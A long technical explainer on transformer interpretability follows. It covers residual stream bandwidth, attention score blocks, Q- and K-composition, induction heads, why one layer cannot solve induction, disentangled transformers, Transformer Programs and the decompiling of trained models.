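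For a model in superposition, labels such as "V1 t_cat" still have an exact meaning as vectors, but we can no longer reliably read them off the state. A large component along V1 t_cat may mean that head 1 retrieved "cat", or it may be the combined effect of several other terms that point partly the same way.

### Residual stream bandwidth

Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect demand for them to be very high. In a standard transformer, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream therefore connects two sets of neurons, one before it and one after, each 100 times as large as the number of stream dimensions. Attention heads alone create much less demand. In the attention-only model with the shape of GPT-2 small, all the heads together have 12 times as many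 output dimensions as the stream has dimensions.

They also found hints that some components free up space. Certain heads attend mainly to their own position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which means they reverse and scale some directions. Such a head can cancel what is already in the stream by writing its negative. Some MLP neurons similarly write roughly the opposite of what they read. Elhage and colleagues caution that these components may delete information only under certain conditions.

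In the recursion, a head that cancels part of the stream adds new paths but no new dimensions, because its output lies in a subspace the stream already uses. A head of width 64 can clear at most 64 dimensions this way, so clearing a stream of width 768 would take all 12 heads of a layer.

The embeddings may leave more of the stream free than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the token embeddings and to the output vectors that turn the final state into a score for each token. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. In models with a wide stream, a relatively small fraction of the dimensions held most of the variation. When they analysed the two sets of vectors together, some dimensions served both sets and others served only one. They conclude that most dimensions are free for other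 layers to store information in.

The dimension of a span counts every direction in which the embeddings vary at all, whereas PCA shows how much they vary in each. The embeddings of 50,000 tokens can therefore span all 768 dimensions of the stream while most of their variation lies in, say, 100. In that case, the claim about subspaces would hold approximately before the first layer, with most of each starting state in those 100 dimensions. Small variation can still matter, because a head's matrices can amplify a weak direction.

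Even in this approximate version, starting the recursion at 100 instead of 768 gives 100 + 12 × 64 = 868 dimensions after one layer, which again exceeds the width of the stream. The concentration that Elhage and colleagues found leaves room for heads to write in, but the heads of a single layer have enough output dimensions to fill it.

If space in the stream is scarce, a larger stream should help. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) replaces the usual stream with a matrix-shaped memory whose size can grow independently of the rest of the model. It reports that enlarging the stream made training use computation, parameters and data more efficiently. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) keeps a vector but makes it wider than the space in which the layers compute. Learned matrices project the stream down before each layer and project the layer's output back up. In the attention-only model with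 the shape of GPT-2 small, a stream 13 times as wide would have room for the embeddings and a separate 64 dimensions for every head. Paths that end in the same head would still share its 64 dimensions unless the heads also became wider.

### An input with only two dimensions

Language models escape the constraint because each token has its own row in the embedding table, free to point in any direction. Models that read numbers often have no such table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LimiX-2M*, studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data, such as house prices from a list of features. The usual design turns a number x into the vector

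xα + β

where α and β are two learned vectors that are the same for every number. However many different numbers the table contains, their embeddings span at most two dimensions. In the recursion, D_0 is at most 2, compared with up to 768 for the model with the shape of GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues first prove a bound for this embedding alone, without position signals or normalisation. A head averages the embedded numbers with its attention weights and multiplies the result by its matrices. Since the weights sum to one, the coefficient of β is always one and only the coefficient of α can vary. The output of H heads is therefore a fixed vector plus H vectors with varying coefficients, so it spans at most H + 1 dimensions. The recursion alone would allow the heads 2H dimensions, so the constraint on the weights removes nearly half of them. The same effect only reduced 256 dimensions to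 249 in the model of Muşat and colleagues.

Their second result adds layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on x, so the coefficients of both directions can now vary. For the numbers in one column of a table, the outputs of the first layer's attention heads lie in an affine subspace of at most 2H dimensions, whatever the width of the stream. A label that identifies the column is the same for every number in that column, so it only shifts this subspace. One of their models has a width of 96 and six heads per attention layer, so with the usual embedding, the attention output for each column could vary in at most 12 dimensions.

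The bound covers only the first layer and one column at a time. Different columns can use different subspaces, and the MLP layers in these models can add more dimensions. To see how much of the stream a trained model needs, Wang and colleagues tested TabPFN-v2, an existing tabular model with a residual stream of width 192. Before each of its 36 attention and MLP modules, they kept only the strongest directions of the input. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking.

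| Directions kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| 192 (all) | 0.918 |
| 100 | 0.918 |
| 50 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 0.767 |

The model performed almost as well using only about a quarter of its directions. These were the strongest directions in whatever data was passing through the model, so the test doesn't show that one fixed set of 50 would work for every table.

Wang and colleagues replaced x with a set of bell-shaped functions of x, each peaking at a different value, so that different numbers produce patterns of strong and weak responses that point in many different directions. In the first three layers, capturing 99 per cent of the signal took 82 per cent more directions than in a baseline of the same size with the usual embedding and the same training set-up. Their model, with about 2 million parameters, outperformed the 7-million-parameter TabPFN-v2 on most benchmarks, though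 it also applied its attention layers in a different order. Widening the stream would not have raised the first-layer limit of 2H, because that limit does not depend on the width d.

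## How later heads and the output layer read the subspaces

Later heads and the output layer receive the path expansion as a single sum, but they read it through fixed matrices, so we can work out what they do with each path subspace separately.

### Attention scores in blocks

The score for attending from position n to position m is

score(n, m) = (W_Q h_n) · (W_K h_m)

Write h_n^P for the part of the state at n that arrived along path P. Replacing both states with sums over paths and multiplying out gives

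score(n, m) = Σ_P Σ_R (W_Q h_n^P) · (W_K h_m^R)

There is one term for each pair of paths, P on the query side and R on the key side. Call each term a score block, to keep it apart from the blocks of coefficients in a state. A head in layer ℓ works on states that have been through ℓ − 1 layers, so each side has (1 + H)^(ℓ−1) paths and the head has

(1 + H)^(2(ℓ−1))

score blocks. A first-layer head has one. A second-layer head has 4 if each layer has a single head, and 169 if each has twelve. In the last layer of an attention-only model with the shape of GPT-2 small, the number is about 3.2 × 10^24. The output layer compares nothing, so it has one block per path, or (1 + H)^L.

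Each attention score is a sum of contributions from the blocks. The head exponentiates the scores, so these contributions multiply in the attention weights. If one block adds 2 to a position's score, the position's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of about 7. If a second block also adds 2, the combined factor is about 55. This lets a head favour positions that meet two conditions at once.

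The *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* study splits scores in a similar way, but by weights instead of paths. It breaks W_Q and W_K into simpler learned parts and writes each head's score as a sum over pairs, with one part from each matrix. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of paths, but it no longer shows which earlier heads the information came through.

### Q- and K-composition

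Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when a later head uses an earlier head's output in its keys, and Q-composition when it uses that output in its queries. K-composition uses a score block with an earlier head on the key side, and Q-composition uses one with an earlier head on the query side.

Suppose head 1 copies the previous token, and head 2 in the next layer gives high scores to matching tokens. Its four score blocks then make four different comparisons:

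| Query side | Key side | High score if | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head | No head | the token at m is the current token | None |
| No head | Head 1 | the token before m is the current token | K |
| Head 1 | No head | the token at m is the one before the current token | Q |
| Head 1 | Head 1 | the tokens before m and before n are the same | Q and K |

### The weights of a trained model

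The model of Muşat and colleagues is small enough that every block can be written out. Each training sequence has 17 tokens: eight item-label pairs, then a query that repeats one of the eight items. The model must supply that item's label. For each sequence, the training program draws 16 distinct tokens from the vocabulary of 32 and pairs them up, so a token can be an item in one sequence and a label in the next.

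Training took 300 steps of 512 new sequences each, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Only the prediction at the query counted towards the loss. Training covered 153,600 of about 10^23 possible sequences, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising them.

Muşat and colleagues rewrote the trained weights in embedding coordinates to interpret them. For the first layer, they calculated the score for every pair of embeddings, which gives a 64 by 64 table. The second layer can also use what head 1 wrote, so its table is 128 by 128 and contains all four score blocks. The output layer's table has 32 rows, one for each token it can predict, and 256 columns, one for each embedding in each of the four path subspaces.

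These tables contain 28,672 numbers, while the model has about 34 million parameters. They are enough to calculate the model's output for any input without using a vector of width 2,048. The first table gives head 1's attention weights, which determine the coefficients after layer 1. Those coefficients and the second table give head 2's attention weights, and the third table turns the final coefficients into predictions.

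The second layer's QK matrix has 2,048² (about 4.2 million) entries. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first 128 span the subspace available after layer 1, every state has zeros in the remaining 1,920 coordinates. Each entry of the QK matrix weights the product of one query-side coordinate and one key-side coordinate, so only 128² = 16,384 entries, about 0.4 per cent of the matrix, can affect a score. For the first layer, the figure is 0.1 per cent.

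The paper's formula for the scores misprints the query matrix W_Q as W_O, which is easy to miss because both matrices have the same shape in this model. The text also appears to swap rows and columns. Below, rows are queries and columns are keys.

An entry's size matters only relative to the other entries in its row. The token coefficients in any block of a state sum to one, so adding the same number to a row's entries for all the tokens in one key-side subspace changes every position's score by the same amount, which the softmax cancels.

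### Three patterns that make an induction head

In each of the three tables, one line of large entries dominates:

| Table | Where the line is | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 scores | Position rows and position columns, just below the diagonal | Attend to the previous position |
| Layer 2 scores | Current-token rows and columns for tokens fetched by head 1, on the diagonal | Attend where the fetched token matches the current one |
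| Output | Columns for tokens fetched by head 2, on the diagonal | Predict the fetched token |

Heads 1 and 2 together form an induction head. Consider the sequence A X B Y B, in which the items A and B have the labels X and Y, and the final B is the query. Suppose head 1 puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous position and spreads the rest evenly over the other positions it can see, and the second table has 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Head 2's score for a position is then 8 times the amount of B that head 1 copied to that position.

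| Position | Token | Amount of B fetched by head 1 | Score | Weight from head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | X | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 3 | B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Y | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.996 |
| 5 | B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.001 |

Head 2 attends almost entirely to Y and copies it into head 2's subspace, where the output layer reads it. The matching step is K-composition because head 1's output feeds into head 2's keys. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A, B, X and Y are, so it works for pairs the model has never seen.

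These three patterns can't be the full solution. At the first position, head 1 can attend only to that position. If the query in the example were A, head 1 would fetch A with weight 1 at position 1 and with weight 0.9 at position 2. Head 2 would then put 0.69 of its weight on the item A and 0.31 on its label X, so the model would predict A instead of X. With eight pairs, this error would affect about one query in eight. Weaker entries elsewhere in the tables could correct it, for instance by lowering the score of any position whose own token is the query.

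Musat and colleagues found such helper entries in deeper models trained to find the token that followed the query, then find what followed that token elsewhere. They kept only the interpretable part of the weights and removed each component that made no difference to performance. The remaining circuits included components that the task doesn't strictly need, which slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A method that only identifies which heads matter would miss these components because they are inside heads that the circuit already uses.

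In a model with more layers, an induction head can use any two heads in different layers. For a three-layer model with one head per layer, Musat and colleagues list three possible pairs: layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each pair uses a different score block or a different layer's table, so we can tell the pairs apart from the score blocks.

### Why one layer is not enough

A first-layer head has only one score block, and no earlier head contributes to it. Its score for a label depends on the label and its position, but not on the item before it. For a single head, this is fatal even with only two pairs. Consider four sequences, all with the query A:

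- A X B Y A, where the answer is X
- B Y A X A, where the answer is X
- B X A Y A, where the answer is Y
- A Y B X A, where the answer is Y

The model's output score for X minus its output score for Y keeps its sign when multiplied by the sum of the exponentiated attention scores, which is always positive. The product is a sum of one number per position, and each number depends only on the token there and its position. The first two sequences together contain the same combinations of token and position as the last two, so the products for each pair must add up to the same total. But a correct model needs a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, so no such model exists, however wide its residual stream.

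With several heads this argument fails, because each head divides by a different total. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit for any number of heads. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They showed that a one-layer transformer needs

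heads × width × bits of precision ≥ c · n

where n is the length of the sequence and c is a constant. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a number of bits that grows only like log n.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants to know the bit at one position, but Alice doesn't know which position. If only Alice can send a message, it needs at least k bits. Now suppose a one-layer transformer can do the induction task.

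1. They build a sequence that alternates between Bob's symbols and Alice's bits and ends with a question mark. Bob's symbols are all 0, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. The correct output at the end is that bit.
2. A head's output at the end is a weighted average over all positions. No weight depends on a neighbouring token, so Alice can calculate her share of the average without knowing Bob's symbols.
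3. For each head, she sends her average value vector and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob adds his own share and reads off the answer.

The length of Alice's message is proportional to heads × width × bits, so this product must grow at least in proportion to k. The proof holds for arbitrary embedding, query, key, value and final output functions, so adding an MLP after the attention layer would not lower this bound.

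The argument from the four sequences explains why the model of Muşat and colleagues needs a second layer, since that model has one head per layer. The theorem does not explain this, because it is about long sequences, and a single head of width 2,048 is probably far wider than the theorem requires for 17 tokens. People who build such circuits by hand also use several layers, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) does when it constructs induction heads.

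### A task that one layer can solve

Some tasks that depend on context don't need composition. In Adhikari's name task, each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model answers. With six names, there are 60 such sequences. The heads in a layer split the stream's eight dimensions, so adding heads does not add parameters.

| Model | Result |
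|---|---|
| No attention layer | Probability of about 1/6 for every name |
| One layer, one head | Probability of about 1/2 for each name in the sequence |
| One layer, two heads | 100 per cent accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position embeddings | About 70 per cent accuracy |

A single head that treats all names alike can't pick out the name that occurs once. Its attention weights on the three name positions, w_2, w_3 and w_4, are the same in every sequence, and it can only raise or lower each name's output score in proportion to that name's total weight. If it lowers the scores, names that don't appear in the sequence score higher. If it raises them, the name that occurs once must have more weight than the repeated name, whichever comes first. That requires both w_2 > w_3 + w_4 and w_3 > w_2 + w_4. Adding the two gives 0 > 2w_4, which is impossible because attention weights are never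 negative. A second head can solve this problem by cancelling the repeated name.

The 70 per cent result suggests that the trained models rely on differences between particular names. Without position embeddings, a model that treated all names alike would change each name's score in proportion to how often it occurs, so it could never score a name that occurs once above both an absent name and one that occurs twice. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, which left none for testing, so the two-head model's perfect score doesn't establish that it learned a general rule.

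Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. To test how the second head used the first head's output, Adhikari subtracted that output from the input to the second head's query, key or value matrix, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for queries, 93 per cent for values and 27 per cent for keys. In the abstract, Adhikari attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys, but these figures suggest that it depends mainly on queries and values. The virtual head depends on the value route, so it is important in this model, unlike in the two-layer language model of Elhage and colleagues.

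The size of the drops calls for some caution. Choosing at random between the two names in the sequence would give 50 per cent accuracy, so a model with accuracy close to zero is systematically wrong. Subtracting the first head's output removed information, but it may also have put the second head into states that did not occur in training.

### Measuring composition in a language model

The two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues studied has far too many tokens and heads for anyone to inspect every block. They used a single number for each pair of heads instead. For K-composition between an earlier head with OV matrix V and a later head with QK matrix W_QK, it is

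‖W_QK V‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖V‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is zero if the later head's keys ignore every direction in which the earlier head writes. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK, and V-composition uses the later head's OV matrix.

Even unrelated heads overlap slightly, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average ratio for random matrices of the same shape. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calculates this chance level exactly. If one head's subspace has a random orientation in a stream of width d, the square of the ratio averages 1/d, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.036 when d is 768.

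The diagram that Elhage and colleagues first published showed a very simple structure. The only clear composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and a few second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. They later found a bug in the code behind it. To save time, the code changed the order of the matrices in a product. This leaves the eigenvalues that matter unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let

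A = [1 0; 0 0] and B = [0 1; 0 0]

with semicolons separating the rows. Then AB has norm 1, while BA is zero.

The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to the kind of match an induction head makes and to filter out other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere, including between two of the induction heads and a head that attends to the last several tokens. This could let those two heads match more than one token of context. Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in other models that appeared to do so.

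Two tests add to the diagram's evidence for induction heads. Elhage and colleagues first gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary language statistics were no help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They then examined the eigenvalues of the relevant score block and of the heads' OV matrices. These should be mostly positive if the score block matches tokens to themselves and the OV matrices copy them, and both sets were strongly positive for all the induction heads. A large composition ratio does not imply this, since the ratio does not measure sign. They caution that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof.

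The ablation by path length found a small effect for virtual heads, but it kept the attention patterns frozen, so it removed only V-composition and left Q- and K-composition intact. A first-layer head can therefore contribute little through virtual heads and still be essential, as the previous-token head is. Among the single-head paths, those through second-layer heads accounted for most of the benefit, which makes sense if the first layer mainly serves to determine where the second attends.

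### What the ratio can miss

The composition ratio gives more weight to directions that a head's matrices amplify. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) discusses this weighting and proposes a measure that compares the subspaces alone. Wang keeps the weighting, arguing that a strongly amplified direction carries more of the signal. Which measure is better depends on the question. If two heads share one strong direction and nothing else, the ratio can be high even though their subspaces barely overlap.

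Both measures also do not account for which states actually occur. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the ratio would include the 1,984 dimensions that head 1's input never occupies, where the weights have no effect on the output. Rewriting the matrices in embedding coordinates first, as they did, avoids the problem, but this does not help in a language model whose embeddings span the whole stream.

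Wang calculated the ratio for every eligible pair of heads in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These models contain MLP layers, so paths through attention heads account for only part of each score, but the ratio can still be calculated from the weights alone. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance for K-composition, and 34 per cent were more than two below. For V-composition, the figures were 25 and 65 per cent. In all seven models, at least half the pairs were below chance for V-composition. Before training, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs crossed the two-standard-deviation threshold in either direction.

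Wang's figures offer little support for the speculation by Elhage and colleagues that virtual heads matter more in larger models, but they don't rule it out. Between a fifth and a third of head pairs were still above chance for V-composition, and a few strong pairs could matter more than many weak ones.

The induction mechanism carries over well to GPT-2 small, which has five heads that behave like induction heads. For all five, the earlier head with the strongest K-composition was the same previous-token head in the fifth layer. But the mechanism is spread over more heads than in the small model. Wang measured how much better GPT-2 small predicted a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their average values removed 61 per cent of this improvement. Doing the same to 30 heads that Wang had identified from the composition ratios,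 including those five, removed 95 per cent. For random groups of 30 heads, distributed across the layers in the same way, the median was 2 per cent.

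## Models that keep each subspace in separate coordinates

When a transformer adds all its heads' outputs into one narrow stream, the path subspaces overlap. Nichani and colleagues describe this as a memory bottleneck. Their disentangled transformer removes the bottleneck by appending each head's output to the state as new coordinates. Every path subspace then has its own coordinates, but the state gets wider with every layer.

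### The disentangled transformer

With S tokens in the vocabulary and T positions, the starting state has S + T coordinates. It contains a 1 in the coordinate for the current token, a 1 in the coordinate for the current position, and zeros elsewhere. In each layer, every head computes attention weights from the whole state, averages the states using those weights, and appends the average. If layer ℓ has m_ℓ heads, the widths are

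d_0 = S + T

d_ℓ = (1 + m_ℓ) d_(ℓ−1)

The width grows by the same factor as the number of paths, so each path gets S + T coordinates.

The heads have no value or output matrices. An ordinary head needs its OV matrix to move an average into a new subspace, but here the model already puts the average in new coordinates. Each head has a single matrix in place of the query and key matrices, and the output layer reads the entire final state.

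The earlier worked example had two tokens, two positions and two layers of one head each. As a disentangled transformer, it would have widths of 4, 8 and 16. Its final state at position 2 would be the sixteen coefficients from the example's table, written in a row:

(0, 1, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05)

The disentangled model's state consists of these coefficients, which in the ordinary model we have to work out from the weights and attention patterns.

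### The equivalence theorem

Nichani and colleagues prove that every attention-only transformer of any width has a disentangled equivalent, with the same number of layers and heads, that gives the same output for every input sequence. Conversely, every disentangled transformer has an ordinary equivalent with the same number of layers and heads, whose residual stream has the disentangled model's final width, d_L. The theorem covers models that add position embeddings at the start and have no normalisation, biases or MLPs.

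To prove the first direction, they collect the transformed embeddings, such as t_cat and V1 t_cat, as the columns of a matrix Z. Before the first layer, Z_0 contains the token and position embeddings. Each layer then adds one transformed copy of the matrix per head:

Z_ℓ = [Z_(ℓ−1), V_1 Z_(ℓ−1), …, V_m Z_(ℓ−1)]

Let c_n be the disentangled state at position n. The proof shows by induction that the ordinary state is always h_n = Z_ℓ c_n. This holds at the start. If it holds for the states entering a layer, an ordinary head's score is

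h_nᵀ W_QK h_m = c_nᵀ (Zᵀ W_QK Z) c_m

A disentangled head with the matrix Zᵀ W_QK Z therefore computes the same scores and the same attention weights. It appends an average of the disentangled states, and the new columns of Z turn this average into exactly what the ordinary head adds to its stream. Multiplying the ordinary output matrix by Z_L gives the disentangled one. (The paper's definition of the new score matrix misprints the value matrix for the key matrix, but the steps that follow use the right one.)

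Conversely, an ordinary stream of width d_L can start with the S + T input coordinates and zeros everywhere else. Each head's OV matrix copies the incoming coordinates into a block that is still zero, so adding the head's output has the same effect as appending it. The heads must be wide enough to copy the whole incoming state, which reaches d_(L−1) dimensions in the last layer. The theorem allows this because it doesn't limit head width.

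### What the equivalence does not give

Few ordinary models have d_L dimensions. For an attention-only model with the shape of GPT-2 small (a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions), d_L is about 1.2 × 10^18. Such a model still has a disentangled equivalent that produces the same outputs, but only the equivalent keeps the paths in separate coordinates.

The score matrices of the equivalent model are also limited in rank. However many rows Zᵀ W_QK Z has, its rank is at most the head width. A disentangled head can match each of 50,000 tokens only to itself, which takes an identity block of rank 50,000. An ordinary head of width 64 can only approximate this, by making each token's query nearly perpendicular to the other tokens' keys.

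*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) cites the theorem to support its claim that the disentangled architecture keeps the representational power of the standard one. This is correct because disentangling a model loses nothing. But an ordinary model of fixed width may not be able to do everything a disentangled model with the same layers and heads can. Muşat and colleagues, who also analyse a disentangled version of their two-layer model, are more precise about this condition and compare the disentangled version to a very wide residual stream in which all activations are almost perpendicular.

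Much later theory uses the architecture because its weights are easy to write down. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs by hand a two-layer model in which k first-layer heads copy the k preceding tokens. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses a version with relative positions, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) calls the disentangled model a reasonable proxy for the standard one. The equivalence theorem supports that claim for questions about what a model can compute, but it doesn't cover theorems about training, because gradient descent acts on different parameters in the two models.

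### Three blocks in a trained model

Nichani and colleagues trained disentangled transformers with two layers of one head each on sequences of 20 positions, with a vocabulary of 10 tokens. For each sequence, they drew a new random table of the probabilities that one token follows another. A fixed graph determined which earlier position, if any, each position depended on. In their main example, the positions formed pairs, and the second token in each pair depended on the first. The model had to predict what would follow the last token, so it needed to estimate the table from the pairs in the sequence.

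The widths are 30, 60 and 120, so the model has 5,700 weights: 900 in the first score matrix, 3,600 in the second and 1,200 in the output matrix. All of them started at zero. After training, only three blocks had grown large:

| Matrix | Block that grows | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| First score matrix | Positions against positions (20 × 20) | The graph of dependencies |
| Second score matrix | Current token against tokens fetched by head 1 (10 × 10) | The identity |
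| Output matrix | Tokens fetched by head 2 (10 × 10) | The identity |

The blocks contain 600 entries, about a tenth of the total. The blocks are the same three patterns that Muşat and colleagues found in their ordinary model, except that the first head attends to the position the graph specifies, which need not be the previous one. Muşat and colleagues had to rewrite their weights in embedding coordinates to see the patterns, but here they are visible directly in the trained matrices. Starting the weights at zero also makes the patterns easier to see, because a weight that training never changes stays at exactly zero instead of keeping a small random value.

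The result holds for other graphs, though less perfectly. On 20 random graphs with only three tokens, the first head put an average of 84 per cent of its weight on the correct earlier position. If each token depends on several earlier positions, a model with one first-layer head per dependency learns to use a different head for each. Those models needed small random starting weights because heads that started out identical would have received identical updates.

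Nichani and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer on the same task. Its stream had width 30, a quarter of the disentangled model's final width, and it had an MLP of width 30 between its attention layers. The 30 fixed random embeddings spanned the whole stream, so head 1 had no free directions to write in. On average, the first layer's attention still approximately matched the graph, so the model can learn this first step without separate coordinates, although they make the weights much easier to read.

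### Transformer Programs

Friedman and colleagues introduced the appended stream for a stricter goal, which was to train transformers, called Transformer Programs, that convert exactly into readable Python code. The stream holds named variables, each with k possible values and its own k coordinates, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. The first two variables are the token and the position. They took the idea of giving each variable its own place from Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), whose *Tracr* compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights.

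Each head has three learned switches, which select one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. It copies the selected value from one position and writes it as a new variable. With L layers of H heads, the final width is

(2 + L · H) k

A disentangled head copies the whole state, so its output is as wide as everything before it. A head in a Transformer Program copies a single variable, so its output always takes k coordinates. For eight heads per layer, with eight tokens and eight positions, the widths are:

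| Layers | Disentangled transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 144 | 80 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 144 |
| 3 | 11,664 | 208 |

The value switch selects one existing path and extends it by one head. The three-layer disentangled model keeps all 729 paths, each with token and position information. The program adds only 24 variables, one per head, and training has to find which ones are useful.

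### What the programs give up

A single head copies only one variable, so it can't pass on both a token and its position. Its score compares only one pair of variables, so unlike an ordinary head, it can't favour positions that meet two conditions at once.

Each query value must also match exactly one key value. A head can match a 4 to a 5, but it can't match a 4 to every number above 4. Finally, each head attends only to the closest match, or to the start of the sequence if nothing matches, so it can't compute a histogram. Friedman and colleagues add heads that count matches and MLPs that act as lookup tables to compensate.

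A model with these constraints can still implement an induction head. On a task with alternating letters and numbers, such as predicting 1 after "a1b2b2a", a program with two layers of one head each reached perfect accuracy on held-out sequences. The first head uses positions for queries and keys, and copies the previous token. The second uses the current token as the query and the first head's output variable as the key. The state has four variables with ten values each, or 40 coordinates.

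Results on harder tasks were mixed. The programs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on five of seven small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing strings, but reached only 76 per cent when ranking tokens by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, with an accuracy gap of over 50 per cent in the hardest setting. But a program outscored the standard transformer at labelling names in news articles, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. That program describes each word with four variables of 32 values each, so it doesn't need a separate coordinate for each of 10,000 words.

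Friedman and colleagues mostly blame training for the failures, since they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks the models failed to learn. During training, each switch is a weighted mixture of its options that gradually sharpens into a single choice. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found direct evidence that going from mixtures to single choices causes problems. Partway through training, one model for adding numbers got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right while its switches were still mixtures, but the program extracted from the same weights got 14.2 per cent.

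They also found that the usual accuracy scores overstate performance because they count each output token separately. Among 2,160 models trained on nine tasks, the best frequency-ranking model predicted 82.9 per cent of tokens correctly but only 16.5 per cent of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1 and 2.7 per cent.

Under the restricted operations, even programs written by hand can require many layers or large lookup tables. Lee and colleagues used n + 2 layers to add numbers of up to n digits. Their program for frequency ranking uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, for sequences of length N and a vocabulary of V tokens. They don't claim that either construction is the smallest possible.

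Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find errors. One program, given seven copies of the same token, counted seven correctly and then output six, because no training example had seven as its answer. But their frequency-ranking programs each have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and they could explain particular mistakes but not the whole method.

Separation also worsened a language model's performance in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), although the restrictions were much milder. The model keeps attention outputs and MLP outputs in two separate streams and controls how much the heads can mix. At 29 million parameters, fully independent heads raised the validation loss by 8 per cent compared with ordinary mixing. The increase was 2.5 per cent when heads could exchange information only through single scaling factors.

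### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues avoid these training drawbacks by translating ordinary transformers into programs after training. Each path has its own variables in the program. For every head and every pair of variables, one line computes a score block with the same kind of matrix as in the equivalence theorem. Another line adds up the blocks, applies the softmax and averages a variable, and the final lines turn the variables into predictions. The program is essentially a disentangled transformer written out line by line, with extra variables for the MLPs.

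The unpruned program for a model with four layers of four heads has 16 million lines. Nearly all of them are score blocks in the last layer, where each head compares 2,000 variables with 2,000 others. An attention-only model of this shape would need about 263,000 lines by the same counting rule. The MLPs add so many lines because the translation gives every variable its own MLP output, which doubles the number of variables in each layer.

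Huang and colleagues prune a program without writing it out in full. They attach trainable gates to groups of lines, and later to smaller parts, and penalize open gates. They then replace the remaining matrices, where possible, with named operations such as "match equal tokens" or "match the previous position".

The four-layer model that finds the most frequent character has a stream of width 256, but its full translation has 20,000 variables. These variables can't all be recovered from the model's final state, but the translation computes them from the input, and only one of them mattered for the predictions. A short program can therefore describe a model whose path subspaces overlap heavily.

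Sorting shows what ordinary heads can do without the restrictions on Transformer Programs. In the decompiled model, one head gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above the current one and lower scores to larger numbers. An MLP then selects the strongest candidate. A head in a Transformer Program can't express this preference, because each query value matches only one key value. The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined has about 300 lines and includes rules such as looking for a 1 near the start of the sequence and a 4 later on. The tasks differ somewhat, since their model sorts up to eight tokens at once while the decompiled model outputs a longer list one number at a time.

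### Where decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Decompilation succeeded mainly for models that still worked on the longer inputs:

| | Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Five models for formal languages worked on longer inputs but failed to decompile because the translation requires layer normalisation to act linearly, and theirs did not.

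Models trained on the same task can differ in whether they decompile. For copying strings without repeats, a model with two layers of one head each had 99 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs and decompiled into an induction head. A model with four layers of four heads each was perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but got none of the longest ones right and did not decompile. To test whether erratic behaviour on long inputs, which a program would have to reproduce, was preventing decompilation, Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis for six such models using only short inputs. Three became decompilable, while the other three did not, even though they gave almost perfect answers on those inputs.

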